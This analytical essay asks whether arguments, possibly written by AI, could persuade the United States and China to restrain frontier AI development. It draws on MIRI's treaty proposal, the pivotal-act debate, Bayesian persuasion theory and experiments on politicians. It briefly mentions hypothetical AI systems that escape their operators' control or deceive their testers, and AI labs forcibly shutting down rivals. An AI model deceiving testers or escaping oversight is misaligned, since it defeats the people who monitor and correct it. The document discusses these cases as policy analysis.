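# The limits of persuasion against states' strategic interests in AI development

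## The question, and the steps between an argument and a policy

The United States and China lead the world in frontier AI, the most capable AI systems at a given time. Some researchers want both governments to slow or halt its development, and several of their plans depend on persuasion, in which someone, perhaps an AI system, gives the leaders of these states good enough reasons to stop. Each state also has a strategic interest in AI, meaning what its government sees as its stake in power and security relative to other states. A government that fears its rival may keep racing, or developing more capable AI as fast as possible to avoid falling behind, even after it accepts the case against doing so. The appeals to Washington and Beijing in 2026 made this theoretical difficulty a practical one.

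### Why some people want a halt

The strongest calls for a halt concern superintelligence, AI that far exceeds people at nearly all intellectual tasks. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian non-profit, believes nobody yet knows how to make such a system do what its developers intend. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) of its proposed treaty says catastrophe is the most likely outcome if anyone builds a superintelligence with present methods. MIRI's co-founder Eliezer Yudkowsky set out the reasoning in *AGI Ruin* (2022). He argued that engineers normally learn by failing and trying again, but that nobody would be left to try again after a failure with a system able to kill everyone.

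Others want a slower pace for less drastic reasons. In *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), Miles Brundage argues that rivalry already leads companies to cut corners on safety and security, and that this will become more dangerous as AI makes cyberattacks and biological weapons easier. Sarah Kreps disagrees in the same collection. She thinks the main danger is a long period in which neither side knows what the other has, so a faster and more open race might be more stable. Her dissent matters because much of the writing on convincing governments assumes that a well-informed listener would want to slow down.

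### Forcing an outcome, or convincing governments

A pivotal act is an action that makes a large and lasting difference to whether AI ends in catastrophe. The original definition required a large positive difference "a billion years later", but *“Pivotal Acts” means something specific*, a post on how people use the term, suggests that most people learned it from context and never read the definition. Yudkowsky argues that such an act is necessary because the technology will spread. Chips are everywhere and researchers keep publishing better algorithms, so he expects that two years after the leading developer can destroy the world, five others will be able to as well. If all the powerful developers hold back, they only delay the catastrophe, unless hardware and software progress stops worldwide. A weak, safe AI does not help either, because it would not stop the other projects. He concludes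 that whoever first controls a powerful AI must use it to stop everyone else.

His usual example was to "burn all GPUs", the chips that developers use to train AI. He meant it as a rough measure of the power required and said he did not advocate it. He also considered a gentler idea, having a language model post scientifically literate arguments on social media. He wrote that this would be "cool" but would not prevent a rival laboratory from destroying the world six months later.

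Two months before *AGI Ruin*, the AI researcher Andrew Critch (2022) criticized plans of this kind in *“Pivotal Act” Intentions*. He had heard the argument for them from dozens of people and accepted its premises that artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI with roughly human abilities across most fields, could cause extinction, and that one safe project does not make the others safe. But he rejected the conclusion that the first successful laboratory should shut down the rest by force. He argued that merely intending to do so does harm, because other institutions stop cooperating with such a laboratory, and its competitors, fearing for their property and even their physical safety, take greater risks to build AGI first.

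Critch's alternative was to convince people outside the laboratory. A company on the way to AGI will probably develop other surprising capabilities first. It can show these to neutral, influential outsiders who had not thought them possible, and those outsiders can then help to bring in regulation. He still wanted humanity to have ways of destroying hardware in an emergency, as long as AI companies were not the ones planning to build them.

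One commenter under Critch's post thought this missed the real disagreement. The commenter argued that people drawn to pivotal acts would gladly leave the job to the United Nations if they thought anyone could convince it to care, and that "humanity should do X" is not a plan. Others in the wider debate pointed to an awkward precedent in gain-of-function research, in which biologists make pathogens more dangerous in order to study them. By 2022 governments had seen many proposals for banning it and many frightening demonstrations, but they had not banned it, even though far less money was at stake than in AI.

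Critch replied to some of this in *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes* (2022). He suggested that several states and companies could each carry out part of a large change, with no single one of them imposing it. He imagined, for example, a much more secure internet, with a network of electromagnetic-pulse emitters to shut down machines that seemed to be running rogue AI. Yudkowsky asked in the comments what violence would be used against countries that refused to let anyone monitor their computers, and who would control the machinery. He added that plans sound less frightening when they are vague. Critch had claimed only that a shared process was safer and more feasible than one laboratory acting alone, not that it would succeed.

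Yudkowsky's question was fair, and MIRI's later treaty contains an explicit answer to it. Signatories could impose sanctions on a state that tried to build superintelligence and, if other methods failed, carry out narrow cyber or military operations against the facilities. So a plan to convince governments may still involve force. A coalition of states would use it instead of a company, and the argument would need to persuade only the states strong enough to form that coalition.

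### What counts as persuasion, and as success

Persuasion means changing what someone believes or values by argument or evidence, without threats, payment or force. Suppose an envoy wants the Chinese leadership to stop training a new system. She would be persuading them if she showed them test results in which a similar system escaped its operators' control, paying them if she offered advanced chips in return for stopping, and threatening them if she warned that missiles would hit the data centre. Showing them forged test results would be deception, which also changes beliefs, but a policy based on a forgery is safe only until an intelligence service discovers it.

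Demonstrations of power can be close to the line between persuasion and force. Critch's list of forcible methods included threats, such as displaying cyber or physical power and then demanding that others shut down "or else". Yet his remedy was also to demonstrate alarming capabilities. A demonstration becomes a threat when the demonstrator makes harm depend on the listener's choice. Critch also counted AI-generated media campaigns against competitors as "social sabotage", even when they used legal means. That is stricter than the definition above, which counts a campaign of honest arguments as persuasion no matter how many of them a machine writes.

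Success means restraint by both the United States and China, where restraint is a real limit on a state's AI development and not just a statement of concern. If only one country stopped, the other would take the lead and the danger would remain. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), the full text of MIRI's draft, begins with these two countries because they are far ahead of the others, which can join later.

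MIRI's proposed terms illustrate how much a real limit would require. They would prohibit any training run above 10<sup>24</sup> floating-point operations, a computer's basic arithmetic steps. By 2025 developers had already trained about thirty models with more than ten times that amount. Even a run at a hundredth of that limit would need approval from American and Chinese inspectors on site. Anyone who owned more than sixteen top-end chips would have to move them into monitored facilities. Sixteen such chips cost about $500,000, and a well-funded university laboratory has about that many.

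MIRI imagines governments working toward this gradually. They would first jointly promise not to use AI to attack critical infrastructure, then set up direct channels between officials and give advance notice of major training runs. These measures might help bring about restraint, but on their own they would let both countries develop AI as fast as before.

### The security dilemma

Political scientists call it a security dilemma when the steps one state takes to feel safe make another feel less safe, so that both arm. For example, two neighbouring states may have no plans to attack each other, but one builds a missile shield to protect itself. The other has relied on its ability to strike back, sees that ability shrinking, and builds more missiles. The first state then feels less safe than when it began, and enlarges the shield.

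In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) start from an assumption made by those who favour racing, that the first state to build a superintelligence would gain a decisive military advantage. On that assumption, they argue, an American project meant only to keep China from getting there first would threaten China's nuclear deterrent. Chinese leaders might rationally consider a limited attack on American data centres and chip factories before the project was complete. James Fearon, writing in the volume by Kreps and colleagues, doubts the premise because he expects nuclear powers to remain able to destroy one another whatever AI can do. But Karl Mueller points out in the same volume that stability depends on what leaders believe about the technology, so even a mistaken fear can start a war.

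This is a problem for anyone whose argument relies on AI being dangerous. Evidence that an AI could overpower humanity is also evidence that it could overpower a rival's armed forces, and a defence ministry may be more interested in the second possibility.

### Five steps

Between an argument and lasting restraint lie five steps.

1. Decision-makers hear the argument and believe it.
2. They then prefer restraint despite the rival. A president may accept that superintelligence could kill everyone and still think it worse, or likelier, that Beijing gets a controllable one first.
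3. Each government can trust the other or check what it is doing. Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, also in the volume by Kreps and colleagues, think checking very hard, because civilian and military AI are so alike that inspectors would have to see a state's military and economic secrets. Katzke and Futerman expect a superintelligence project to stand out clearly from civilian uses.
4. The government's own agencies, firms and legislature comply. In MIRI's scheme, this includes companies giving up private control of their chips and a domestic agency policing research.
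5. The limit survives the next leader or the next threat. MIRI's draft itself lets a state withdraw on twelve months' notice.

Some invented numbers show how the steps combine. If each of the five steps has a 0.7 chance of success, the chance of passing all five is 0.7<sup>5</sup>, or about 0.17. A perfect argument, which every decision-maker hears and believes, would raise the chance at the first step to 1. The other four steps would stay at 0.7, so the total would be 0.7<sup>4</sup>, or about 0.24, and the plan would still fail about three times in four.

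Nobody has measured these chances, and the steps are not independent. A frightened leader will press reluctant agencies harder and accept more intrusive inspection, so a better argument could also raise the chances of the later steps. It could also lower them if the leader mainly learns from it how much the rival could gain by cheating. The calculation also treats Washington and Beijing as one listener, although the argument has to succeed in both.

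The result also depends heavily on which step is weak. If belief is at 0.1 and every other step is at 0.9, a perfect argument raises the total from about 0.07 to about 0.66. If the preference for restraint is at 0.1 and the other steps are at 0.7, the same argument raises the total only from about 0.02 to about 0.03.

### Would an informed government stop?

Yudkowsky and Nate Soares think that belief is the weak step. The website for their 2025 book answers the question *Wouldn’t some nations reject a ban?* with "Not if they understand the threat." They argue that leaders who expected themselves and their children to die would sign a treaty and help enforce it. They note that even North Korea, which built nuclear weapons against international law, has not used them. They still want monitoring and enforcement for states that fail to understand the threat.

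Yudkowsky's emphasis has changed since 2022, when he treated agreement among the powerful as mere delay. He and Soares now say that eighty years of delay might well be enough. MIRI's draft also partly meets his old objection by restricting research on algorithms and chips as well as large training runs. Katzke and Futerman take no position on how likely a loss of control is, but they reach a similar hope. They argue that informed states that put survival first should prefer mutual restraint, and race only if they expect others to.

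People on the other side think rivalry makes the quality of the argument nearly irrelevant. *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, a post written against this view, quotes a blunt version. The quoted writer argues that nuclear deterrence works because a state under attack can fire back, but a state that has stopped developing AI cannot retaliate if its rival secretly builds a superintelligence that works as intended. The writer concludes that stopping makes no sense unless the chance of catastrophe is "well north of 50%", and that "there is no pause button" anyway. ChinaTalk's *AI Race* argues more mildly that the dangers of AI deserve weight, but so does the danger of developing it more slowly than a competitor, since even a short lag may have long-term consequences.

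The two camps disagree less than they seem to, because both make their answer depend on how likely leaders think catastrophe is. Yudkowsky and Soares concede that a state might be reckless enough to gamble if it saw a 95 per cent chance of great wealth and power and a 5 per cent chance of killing everyone. Payoff models of the race quantify that trade-off. A leader who once ignored the danger and now puts it at 20 per cent has been persuaded of a great deal, but by the racing side's reckoning should still race. Advocates of a halt therefore have to show that catastrophe is probable, which is much harder than showing that it is possible.

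MIRI replies to the objection that states lack the political will for a treaty by saying that this is often true of a policy "right up until it suddenly isn't". It says that an alarming crisis or near miss, a groundswell of public support, or a better understanding of the danger among policymakers might change this. An advocate with access to policymakers can try to improve their understanding directly, but a near miss would give them evidence that no advocate can supply in advance.

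## How far a perfect persuader can move a rational listener

An advocate who gets a hearing still has to change the listener's mind. Economists have worked out how far a perfect persuader can move a rational listener. In their analysis, a rational listener starts with a probability that the claim is true (her prior) and revises it by Bayes's rule, under which the weight of evidence depends on how much more likely it would be if the claim were true than if it were false.

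### The average cannot move

*Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2011) describes a prosecutor who wants a conviction whether or not the defendant is guilty. The judge initially puts the probability of guilt at 0.3, and she convicts if the evidence leaves it at 0.5 or above. The prosecutor chooses the investigation, for example which forensic tests to order, but must report the result honestly, and the judge knows all this. An investigation that always found the truth would convict 30 per cent of defendants. The prosecutor does better with one that incriminates every guilty defendant and three in seven of the innocent ones. The judge then convicts 60 per cent of defendants, although she knows that 70 per cent are innocent.

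The prosecutor cannot get more than that, because the judge's average belief after the evidence must equal her belief before it. If she expected the evidence to make her more suspicious on average, she should be more suspicious already. In this example her belief falls to 0 in 40 per cent of cases and rises to 0.5 in the other 60 per cent, which averages 0.3.

A leader might see a 0.2 chance that a planned AI system is dangerous and would halt the project only if her estimate rose to at least 0.6. If she is rational, the estimates she might hold after hearing the persuader must average 0.2, weighted by their probability. Her estimate is at least 0.6 when she halts the project and at least zero when she doesn't, so the probability of a halt multiplied by 0.6 cannot exceed 0.2. The probability of a halt therefore cannot exceed one in three.

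The test that reaches this limit sounds an alarm for every dangerous system and for one safe system in six. Of thirty systems, the leader expects six to be dangerous and twenty-four safe. The test sounds ten alarms, six true and four false, so an alarm raises her belief that a system is dangerous to exactly 0.6. Kamenica and Gentzkow prove that no other form of communication would serve the speaker better. A more sceptical leader, with a prior of 0.05, would halt at most one time in twelve.

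The one-in-three limit is an average over cases in which the danger is real and cases in which it is not. In the example, the leader halts all six dangerous projects. An advocate who wants a halt only when the danger is real can get it by revealing everything, so the limit is a problem only for an advocate who wants a halt whether or not the danger is real.

A shortage of good evidence is a more serious limit. Nobody can test a superintelligence before someone builds one, so advocates have to use weaker tests on less capable systems. Suppose the best available test flags 80 per cent of dangerous systems and 30 per cent of safe ones. A flag would raise the leader's belief only from 0.2 to 0.4. No selection or repackaging of the results could get her to the 0.6 she needs to order a halt, so the chance of a halt would be zero.

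### When speaker and listener want different things

Kamenica and Gentzkow's prosecutor cannot lie about the result. Much of what officials hear has no such guarantee. It is cheap talk, meaning statements that have no direct consequences for the speaker and don't commit the speaker to anything. In *Strategic Information Transmission*, Crawford and Sobel (1982) studied an expert who knows the facts and can say anything, and a listener who knows what the expert wants. They found that the expert in effect reveals only a range in which the truth lies, and conveys less information as the two sides' interests diverge.

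For example, suppose danger runs from 0 to 1 and the leader considers every value equally likely. She wants the strictness of her policy to match the danger, but her adviser always wants it 0.1 stricter. If she took his figures literally, he would add 0.1 to them, and if she subtracted 0.1, he would add more, so she could not rely on exact figures. He can credibly tell her only whether the danger is below or above 0.3, and she responds by setting her policy at the midpoint of that range, 0.15 or 0.65. When the danger is exactly 0.3, he wants a policy of 0.4, which is equally far from both. He prefers 0.15 when the danger is lower and 0.65 when it is higher, so he has no reason to misreport.

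The persuader could distinguish up to seven ranges for the listener when the gap between their wishes was 0.01, but he could tell her nothing when the gap was 0.25 or more.

The loss is large for an adviser with something alarming to report. In the example, the listener can't tell an adviser who knows the danger is 0.95 from one who knows it is 0.35. Officials have grounds to suspect that a speaker's goals differ from their own when the speaker is a group founded to slow AI down, or a company whose competitors would suffer from a new rule. They have stronger grounds when the speaker is a rival government.

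Evidence that the listener can verify eases this problem. Kamenica and Gentzkow also consider a lobbyist who may fund a study to influence a politician. The lobbyist's ideal policy depends partly on the facts and partly on a fixed agenda. The lobbyist does best to fund a fully revealing study if the facts carry more than half the weight, and no study if they carry less than half. This holds however extreme the agenda is. A politician dealing with an AI safety group might therefore ask which findings would make the group relax its demands, since a group with radical aims may still have good reason to produce honest research.

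### Why skill can defeat itself

A listener also has to consider how often a speaker would sound convincing if the claim were false. The table gives invented cases for a listener with a prior of 0.2.

| Chance of convincing when right | Chance of convincing when wrong | Listener's belief after a convincing case |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 20% | 0.43 |
| 95% | 90% | 0.21 |
| 95% | 15% | 0.61 |

The second arguer is far more skilled than the first but hardly moves the leader, because a convincing case is almost no evidence when it comes from someone who can nearly always make one. To raise the leader's probability from 0.2 to 0.6, a speaker must be six times as likely to convince when right as when wrong. Greater skill helps only if it raises that ratio.

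The psychiatrist Scott Alexander made the point informally in his 2013 essay *Epistemic Learned Helplessness*. As a young man he read Immanuel Velikovsky, who rewrote ancient history around cosmic catastrophes, and found him obviously right. Then he found the rebuttals obviously right, and then the rebuttals to the rebuttals. He stopped switching sides after reading other cranks, who were nearly as persuasive but contradicted one another. He concluded that he could not judge arguments in that field. If an argument would sound equally good whether it was true or false, he wrote, "I should ignore it and stick with my prior."

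A minister who receives a persuasive AI-written case for halting AI development could test it by asking the same system for the best case against. If both seem unanswerable, she has learned that the system is good at arguing, but she still knows very little about whether to halt.

Alexander wrote that people who never learn this defence are more likely to become terrorists or cranks, but are also the only ones who can discover that something basic is wrong. On his later blog, Astral Codex Ten, he added that a bias strong enough to make people reject false conspiracy theories would make them reject true ones too. A leader who relies on this defence stays at 0.2 even when the danger is real and the argument is sound.

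Real listeners may make too little allowance for a persuader's incentives, and *Using Models to Persuade* (Schwartzstein and Sunderam, 2019) cites evidence that they do. Experiments are needed to measure how far AI systems actually move people. A large effect would mean that the listeners were not the careful reasoners the theory describes, so it would not contradict the theory.

### Where the ceiling gives way

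The theory assumes that the listener has already drawn every conclusion that follows from what she knows, which no real person has done. Aragones, Gilboa and colleagues point out in *Fact-Free Learning* that people can learn without new facts, by noticing a regularity in the facts they already have, and prove that finding such regularities can be computationally hard.

Wojtowicz (2024), in *When and Why is Persuasion Hard?*, proved that it can be computationally hard for a speaker to find a set of facts that together would raise a listener's belief above some threshold. Each fact can change the significance of the others, so in the worst case the speaker may have to search through the combinations, and thirty facts have more than a billion. Once someone has found a suitable set, the listener can quickly check that it supports the conclusion. This helps to explain why people can be persuaded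 even when all the facts are public, and it suggests an advantage for an AI that can search more combinations than any human adviser. But the listener's check doesn't cover the facts that the speaker left out, which might still overturn the conclusion.

A speaker can also offer a new interpretation of known facts. In one of Schwartzstein and Sunderam's examples, an investor thinks a fund has a 20 per cent chance of being good and would buy if he thought the chance was at least 50 per cent. The fund then has a year of high returns. The investor believes that good funds have such years 75 per cent of the time and bad ones 25 per cent, so his estimate rises to 43 per cent. A broker tells him that good funds always have high returns and bad ones have them only about 19 per cent of the time. This explains the year's result just as well, so the investor's estimate rises to 57 per cent and he buys.

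The broker cannot go much further. If she claimed that only good funds ever have high returns, the high returns would be surprising, since good funds are rare, and the investor would prefer his own explanation. Schwartzstein and Sunderam find that competition tightens this limit, because rival persuaders win by offering explanations that make the facts look unsurprising, which gives listeners no reason to change their minds.

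In *Tailored Stories*, Chiara Aina derives limits on how far a speaker can persuade people by offering interpretations of different possible results, as when a politician wants voters to believe in him whether he wins or loses an election. An advocate might similarly say of AI testing that a model which deceives its testers is dangerous and one which behaves well is hiding something. Either result could justify more worry, but a rational listener cannot expect to become more worried whichever one occurs.

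Alonso and Câmara (2016) show in *Bayesian Persuasion with Heterogeneous Priors* that a difference in priors gives the speaker no additional ways to move the listener. It changes how likely each of them thinks the various outcomes are. For example, with the test that catches every dangerous system and gives a false alarm for one safe system in six, the leader, who puts the probability of danger at 0.2, expects an alarm a third of the time. An advocate who puts it at 0.9 expects one about 92 per cent of the time, and a sceptic who puts it at 0.02 expects one about 18 per cent of the time.

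*Information Validates the Prior* (Kartik, Lee and Suen, 2020) proves the general version, in which each side expects better evidence to bring the other closer to its own view. Both sides therefore have a reason to want more research. According to *Slow persuasion* (2019), a sufficiently patient persuader will reveal everything if the research is useful and differing priors are the only source of conflict. But only one side can be right about where the evidence will lead, and the advocate's confidence does not affect the test's result.

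Kamenica and Gentzkow's ceiling applies to changes in the leader's beliefs, not her values. Her threshold of 0.6 reflects how she weighs a catastrophe against losing a lead over her rival. If someone convinced her to care more about future generations and the threshold fell to 0.3, the best test could lead her to halt two times in three, and if it fell to 0.2, she would halt without any new evidence.

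Some arguments do not require the listener to trust their author. When a computer checks every step of a mathematical proof, even a brilliant, dishonest author has almost no chance of getting a false one accepted, so skill helps only the side that is right. If an arguer can produce a convincing argument for 95 per cent of true claims but only 1 per cent of false ones, a rational listener who gives a claim a 20 per cent chance of being true should raise that to 96 per cent after seeing a convincing argument for it.

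### Which of these fits claims about AI danger

Claims about existing systems come closest to the checked proof. If a company reports that its model escaped from a test environment, a government with access to the model can ask its own engineers to repeat the test. Critch's plan to show surprising capabilities to neutral outsiders is strong for the same reason, since the outsiders would not have to take the laboratory's word for anything.

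An advocate can also persuade a rational listener by pointing out consequences she has overlooked. Yudkowsky's argument that nobody would be left to try again after the first failure uses ideas that any minister already understands. A minister who had never put them together could follow the steps herself and might change her mind considerably in an afternoon. Once she has absorbed the argument, though, a more eloquent version gives her no further reason to change her mind.

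The claim that a superintelligence would probably kill everyone is much harder to check. A computer can confirm that a conclusion follows from its premises, but here people dispute the premises, such as whether methods that control today's systems would fail on far more capable ones. The leader has to extrapolate, and different extrapolations can fit the same record. A critique of *AI 2027*, a forecast of very rapid progress, found that another simple curve fitted the past data equally well and gave drastically different predictions. The economist Tyler Cowen, whose blog Marginal Revolution quoted the critique, has long called for peer review and formal models of claims about AI doom. Those would make the reasoning easier to inspect, but they could not settle which of two equally good fits will hold for systems that nobody has built, so a leader's answer would still depend heavily on their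 prior.

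## What experiments show about changing politicians' minds

Several research teams have run experiments on how politicians respond to evidence. The participants were usually mayors, local councillors and state legislators, because there are enough of them for a study. The topics were mostly domestic, such as schools and taxes. None of the experiments tested a head of government deciding on a security programme, so the results apply to AI rivalry only by analogy.

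### Getting politicians to look

Politicians may not read the information meant to change their minds. American legislators often misjudge what their constituents want. In *Correcting Bias in Perceptions of Public Opinion Among American Elected Officials*, Kalla and Porter (2020) invited 2,346 of them to view a dashboard of constituents' opinions. Despite extensive outreach, only 11 per cent opened it in one experiment and 2.3 per cent in another. Those who did were no more accurate about their constituents' views.

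An earlier experiment in New Mexico went much better. In the summer of 2008, researchers surveyed 10,690 residents about the governor's spending proposals for a special session of the state legislature. They gave a random half of the legislators the results for their own districts, and those legislators were much more likely than the rest to vote as their constituents wished. The legislators may have used the results because they concerned a decision they were about to make.

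Coppock (2016), in *Information Spillovers*, corrected his earlier claim that the New Mexico results had also swayed like-minded colleagues who never received them. He had made a coding error, and the corrected analysis gave too little evidence to support the claim. An advocate who convinces some members of Congress can't assume that they will persuade the others.

Politicians' misjudgements of voters can be reduced, though. MPSA's *Understanding and reducing biases in elite beliefs about the electorate* describes a Swiss experiment in which legislators' beliefs about voters became more accurate after simple prompts discouraged them from relying on the examples that came most easily to mind. A president also has staff to brief her, so an argument that convinces the right adviser may get attention more easily than an unsolicited dashboard did.

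### How much weight officials give to a study

Hjort, Moreira and colleagues (2021), in *How Research Affects Policy*, measured how much a single study changed the views of 764 Brazilian municipal officials, most of them mayors. Each official guessed how much an early-childhood programme would raise children's test scores in their own municipality. They could then bid for the result of a real study, using tickets in a lottery for a trip to the United States. They were curious enough to offer an average of 45 of their 100 tickets, worth about $36.

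After seeing a study's result, the officials guessed again. On average, the new guess gave about two-thirds of the weight to their earlier guess and one-third to the study. They showed no sign of favouring results that confirmed their existing views. But 28 per cent did not change their guess, and 15 per cent moved further from the study's finding. Rounding accounts for some of this, because the tablet accepted answers only in steps of 0.1, so a change from 0.46 to 0.54 would have been recorded as no change.

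Suppose the leader in the earlier example, who saw a 0.2 chance that an AI system was dangerous, received an expert report that put the chance at 0.8. If she gave it as much weight as these officials gave a study, her estimate would rise to about 0.4. The officials gave a second study roughly 30 per cent less weight, so a second such report would raise her estimate to about 0.5, still below the 0.6 at which she would order a halt. Nobody knows whether presidents would weigh AI forecasts the way mayors weigh research on small children, but the example shows how a leader can be open to evidence and still not act.

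The officials also responded too little to the quality of the evidence. A Colombian study had eleven times as many participants as a Jamaican one. By a rough calculation, a rational listener would have given the Colombian study about eleven times as much weight relative to her earlier belief, but the officials gave it less than twice as much.

Vivalt and Coville (2023), in *How Do Policymakers Update Their Beliefs?*, studied 400 people at the World Bank, the Inter-American Development Bank and their workshops. About a fifth were government policymakers, and the rest were aid-agency staff and researchers. The policymakers had higher expectations of development programmes than the researchers did and were more certain of them, although they said they knew the programmes less well.

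The participants gave more weight to good news than to bad when they saw new results. They also seemed to pay too little attention to margins of error, though the evidence for this was weaker. In Vivalt and Coville's simulation, a typical participant who had seen six studies of a programme to raise school enrolment would expect a gain of 4.5 percentage points, while a rational one would expect 4.1. The typical participant's range of likely values would also be about a third too narrow.

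These errors are modest, and policymakers were no more prone to them than researchers. The errors could still matter for AI. An official who expects her country's AI programme to go well might take a reassuring safety test more seriously than an alarming one of equal quality.

### From a changed belief to a changed policy

Hjort and colleagues also tested whether research changes what mayors do. At a convention in 2016 they chose 881 of 1,818 mayors at random and invited them to a 45-minute session on letters that remind people to pay their taxes. An instructor presented trials in which such letters had increased payment, and gave the mayors a short printed summary. About 38 per cent of those invited came.

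Interviewers who did not know which mayors had been invited telephoned the municipalities 15 to 24 months later. In the comparison group, 32 per cent were using reminders. Attending the session raised the figure by about 10 percentage points, with a standard error of 5.3 points, so the true effect could plausibly be anywhere from almost nothing to about 20 points. Tax officials reported a similar increase, so the mayors were probably not just telling researchers what they wanted to hear. The officials also had more accurate beliefs about the letters, which suggests that the mayors had passed the information to the people who would have to act on it.

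The 10-point figure applies to mayors who chose to attend. Hjort, Moreira and Santini, in *Measuring the impact of information on mayors' policy decisions*, estimate that an invitation alone had an effect of 4 points. On that estimate, 881 invitations led to about 35 more municipalities using the letters. That is a respectable result for a 45-minute talk, but the policy was cheap and easy, and mayors could expect it to raise revenue. The experiment also can't separate the effect of the evidence from that of a recommendation by a trusted organization.

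Vivalt and Coville found that evidence also affected spending. Their participants divided a small sum between cash transfers, school meals and further research, knowing the researchers would carry out one participant's choice. Those shown larger benefits from cash transfers gave them 7.1 percentage points more of the money. Those shown wide margins of error gave them 8.4 points less, so participants did take uncertainty into account when they had to make a choice.

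### Evidence against one's own side

Danish parties have fought for decades over whether local councils should run services themselves or contract them out to private firms, and researchers chose this dispute for an experiment. In November 2014 they wrote to all 2,445 councillors, and 954 took part. Participants first gave their views on public and private services. Later they saw invented figures for two suppliers and had to say which had performed better.

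One version gave the numbers of satisfied and dissatisfied parents at two schools. Councillors had to work out the satisfaction rates themselves, which were 84 per cent at one school and 75 per cent at the other. When the schools were labelled only A and B, about three-quarters of councillors chose correctly, whatever their politics. But politics made a large difference when the table identified one school as public and the other as private. Between 84 and 98 per cent of councillors answered correctly when the figures fully supported their views, but only 38 to 61 per cent did when the figures most contradicted them, compared with the 50 per cent expected from random guessing.

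Psychologists call this motivated reasoning, which means interpreting evidence to support what one already believes or wants. The researchers also tested a less heated subject, road maintenance. They found the same pattern when the figures showed that the private supplier had done better, but the result was inconclusive when the public supplier had done better.

The researchers then tested whether more evidence would help. Councillors saw success rates at a public and a private rehabilitation centre for one, three or five kinds of injury, with the same centre ahead on every injury shown. When the private centre was ahead, the gap in correct answers between councillors likely to favour it and those likely to oppose it grew from 28 to 50 percentage points as the evidence increased from one item to five. Most of the growth came from supporters, who became better at reading figures they liked,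 while opponents changed little.

The gap grew by about as much when the public centre was ahead, but that increase was not statistically significant. The researchers concluded only that more evidence failed to make politicians better at reading unwelcome facts, not that it made them worse.

The basic pattern has other explanations. A councillor who has seen many good public schools might reasonably doubt one table that favours a private school. But the question asked her to judge only by the table, and further figures pointing the same way should have reduced her doubt. She might also have known the right answer and given the other one out of loyalty, since the councillors knew that the figures were fictitious and nothing depended on their answers.

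### When politicians have to defend a judgement

Democracies expect politicians to explain themselves in debates and interviews, which might make them more careful. In another Danish experiment, 889 councillors answered questions about figures on care for the elderly, and some knew in advance that they would have to write an argument for someone who disagreed. The table compares their correct answers with those of a sample of the public.

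| Who answered | Figures fully support their view | Figures fully contradict it | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Councillors, no justification | 92% | 57% | 35 points |
| Councillors, justification required | 98% | 44% | 54 points |
| Public, no justification | 83% | 32% | 51 points |
| Public, justification required | 81% | 47% | 34 points |

Having to justify an answer made the councillors more biased. It seemed to make members of the public less biased, but that change was only marginally significant. Laziness doesn't obviously explain the councillors' result, because in a separate test councillors who had to give reasons spent 21 per cent longer looking at the information.

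The increase in bias appeared among councillors with at least five years in office but not among those first elected a year earlier. Experienced councillors tended to cite the figures when these suited them and to bring up local conditions otherwise. The researchers suspected that politicians learn this on the job because voters punish inconsistency, but they had not designed the experiment to test that. Both Danish experiments drew on the same body of councillors in late 2014, so together they are weaker evidence than two studies in different countries would be.

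A politician can also accept a fact and change what she thinks matters. In an earlier experiment, more liberal politicians usually ranked academic results below pupils' well-being, but they reversed the order when public schools had the better academic results. This is a problem for the model of the leader who halts an AI project once she puts the danger at 0.6, because the model treats her threshold as fixed. If a report raised her estimate to 0.6 and she responded by deciding that losing to China would be even worse than she had thought, her threshold might rise to 0.8, and the project would continue.

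### Why the mayors listened and the councillors misread

The results probably differ because the Danish evidence threatened positions that politicians had already taken. Many Danish councillors had campaigned for or against private services, whereas Brazilian mayors had not staked their careers on opposing reminder letters. Hjort and colleagues describe Brazilian politics at the time as very polarized, so a general lack of political conflict can't explain the Brazilian results. However, they chose subjects that were not part of that conflict, and they warn that politicians might respond differently to evidence about a more controversial policy.

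The tasks also differed. The Brazilian researchers told officials what each study had found, whereas the Danish councillors had to calculate percentages, which left more room for a convenient mistake. The Brazilian mayors also had a reason to get the answer right, because they wanted the tax revenue.

The results don't contradict each other, because the Danish experiments measured whether councillors could read a table, not how they later voted. A councillor who misread the table might still change her mind after a year of complaints from parents.

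### Whether officials differ from the public

Senior officials are hard to recruit for experiments, so it would be useful to know whether ordinary people are a fair substitute. The political scientist Joshua Kertzer collected experiments that researchers had run on both ordinary people and political elites, including politicians, civil servants and military officers. *Replication of “Re-Assessing Elite-Public Gaps in Political Behavior” by Joshua Kertzer* (Guntermann and Lenz, 2022) reports that the two groups' responses differed significantly in only 19 of his 162 comparisons. Kertzer also found that their views on foreign policy were similar after he allowed for demographic differences. Marginal Revolution's *Are the elites worse than you think?* (2020) takes this to mean that elites argue from the biases of their class and background, not from their expertise.

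Kertzer's count is weaker evidence than it looks that elites and the public respond alike. Guntermann and Lenz removed placebo tests and other unsuitable cases, leaving 139 comparisons. The experiment had clearly moved the public in only 28 of them, and elites in only 30. An argument that moves neither group will seem to affect both alike. In 19 of the 30 cases where elites did respond, their response differed significantly from the public's. The Danish justification experiment is a case of this kind, so an AI system that persuades members of the public may not do as well with ministers.

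Foreign-policy professionals also misread the public. *Elite Misperceptions in Foreign Policy* (Kertzer, Busby and colleagues, 2025) compared surveys of 4,852 professionals with surveys of 13,687 American adults, all conducted between 2004 and 2024. The professionals, who worked in government, Congress, universities, think tanks and the media, consistently thought the public was more isolationist than it was. In an accompanying experiment, they underestimated how strongly the public responds to the positions of international organizations.

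An official who privately favours an agreement on AI might therefore drop it because she wrongly expects voters to reject it. Correcting that belief could be easier than changing her mind about AI, since it would let her do what she already wants. But Kalla and Porter's experiments suggest that sending her the polling would not be enough to correct it.

Researchers can recruit people who are closer to security decisions than Danish councillors are. The political scientist Anton Peez, for example, worked on a paired experiment about Russia's 2022 invasion of Ukraine that included 253 US executive staffers. But staffers do not have a president's responsibility for the outcome, or face the political consequences she would face for backing down.

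### Evidence about AI in a contest with a rival

A proposal to halt frontier AI resembles the Danish dispute over schools more than it resembles the reminder letters. A halt would be expensive, and a politician known for standing up to China might find a warning about American AI unwelcome, just as a supporter of private schools dislikes hearing that a public school has good results. The Brazilian mayors also had no rival who would gain if they acted on the evidence.

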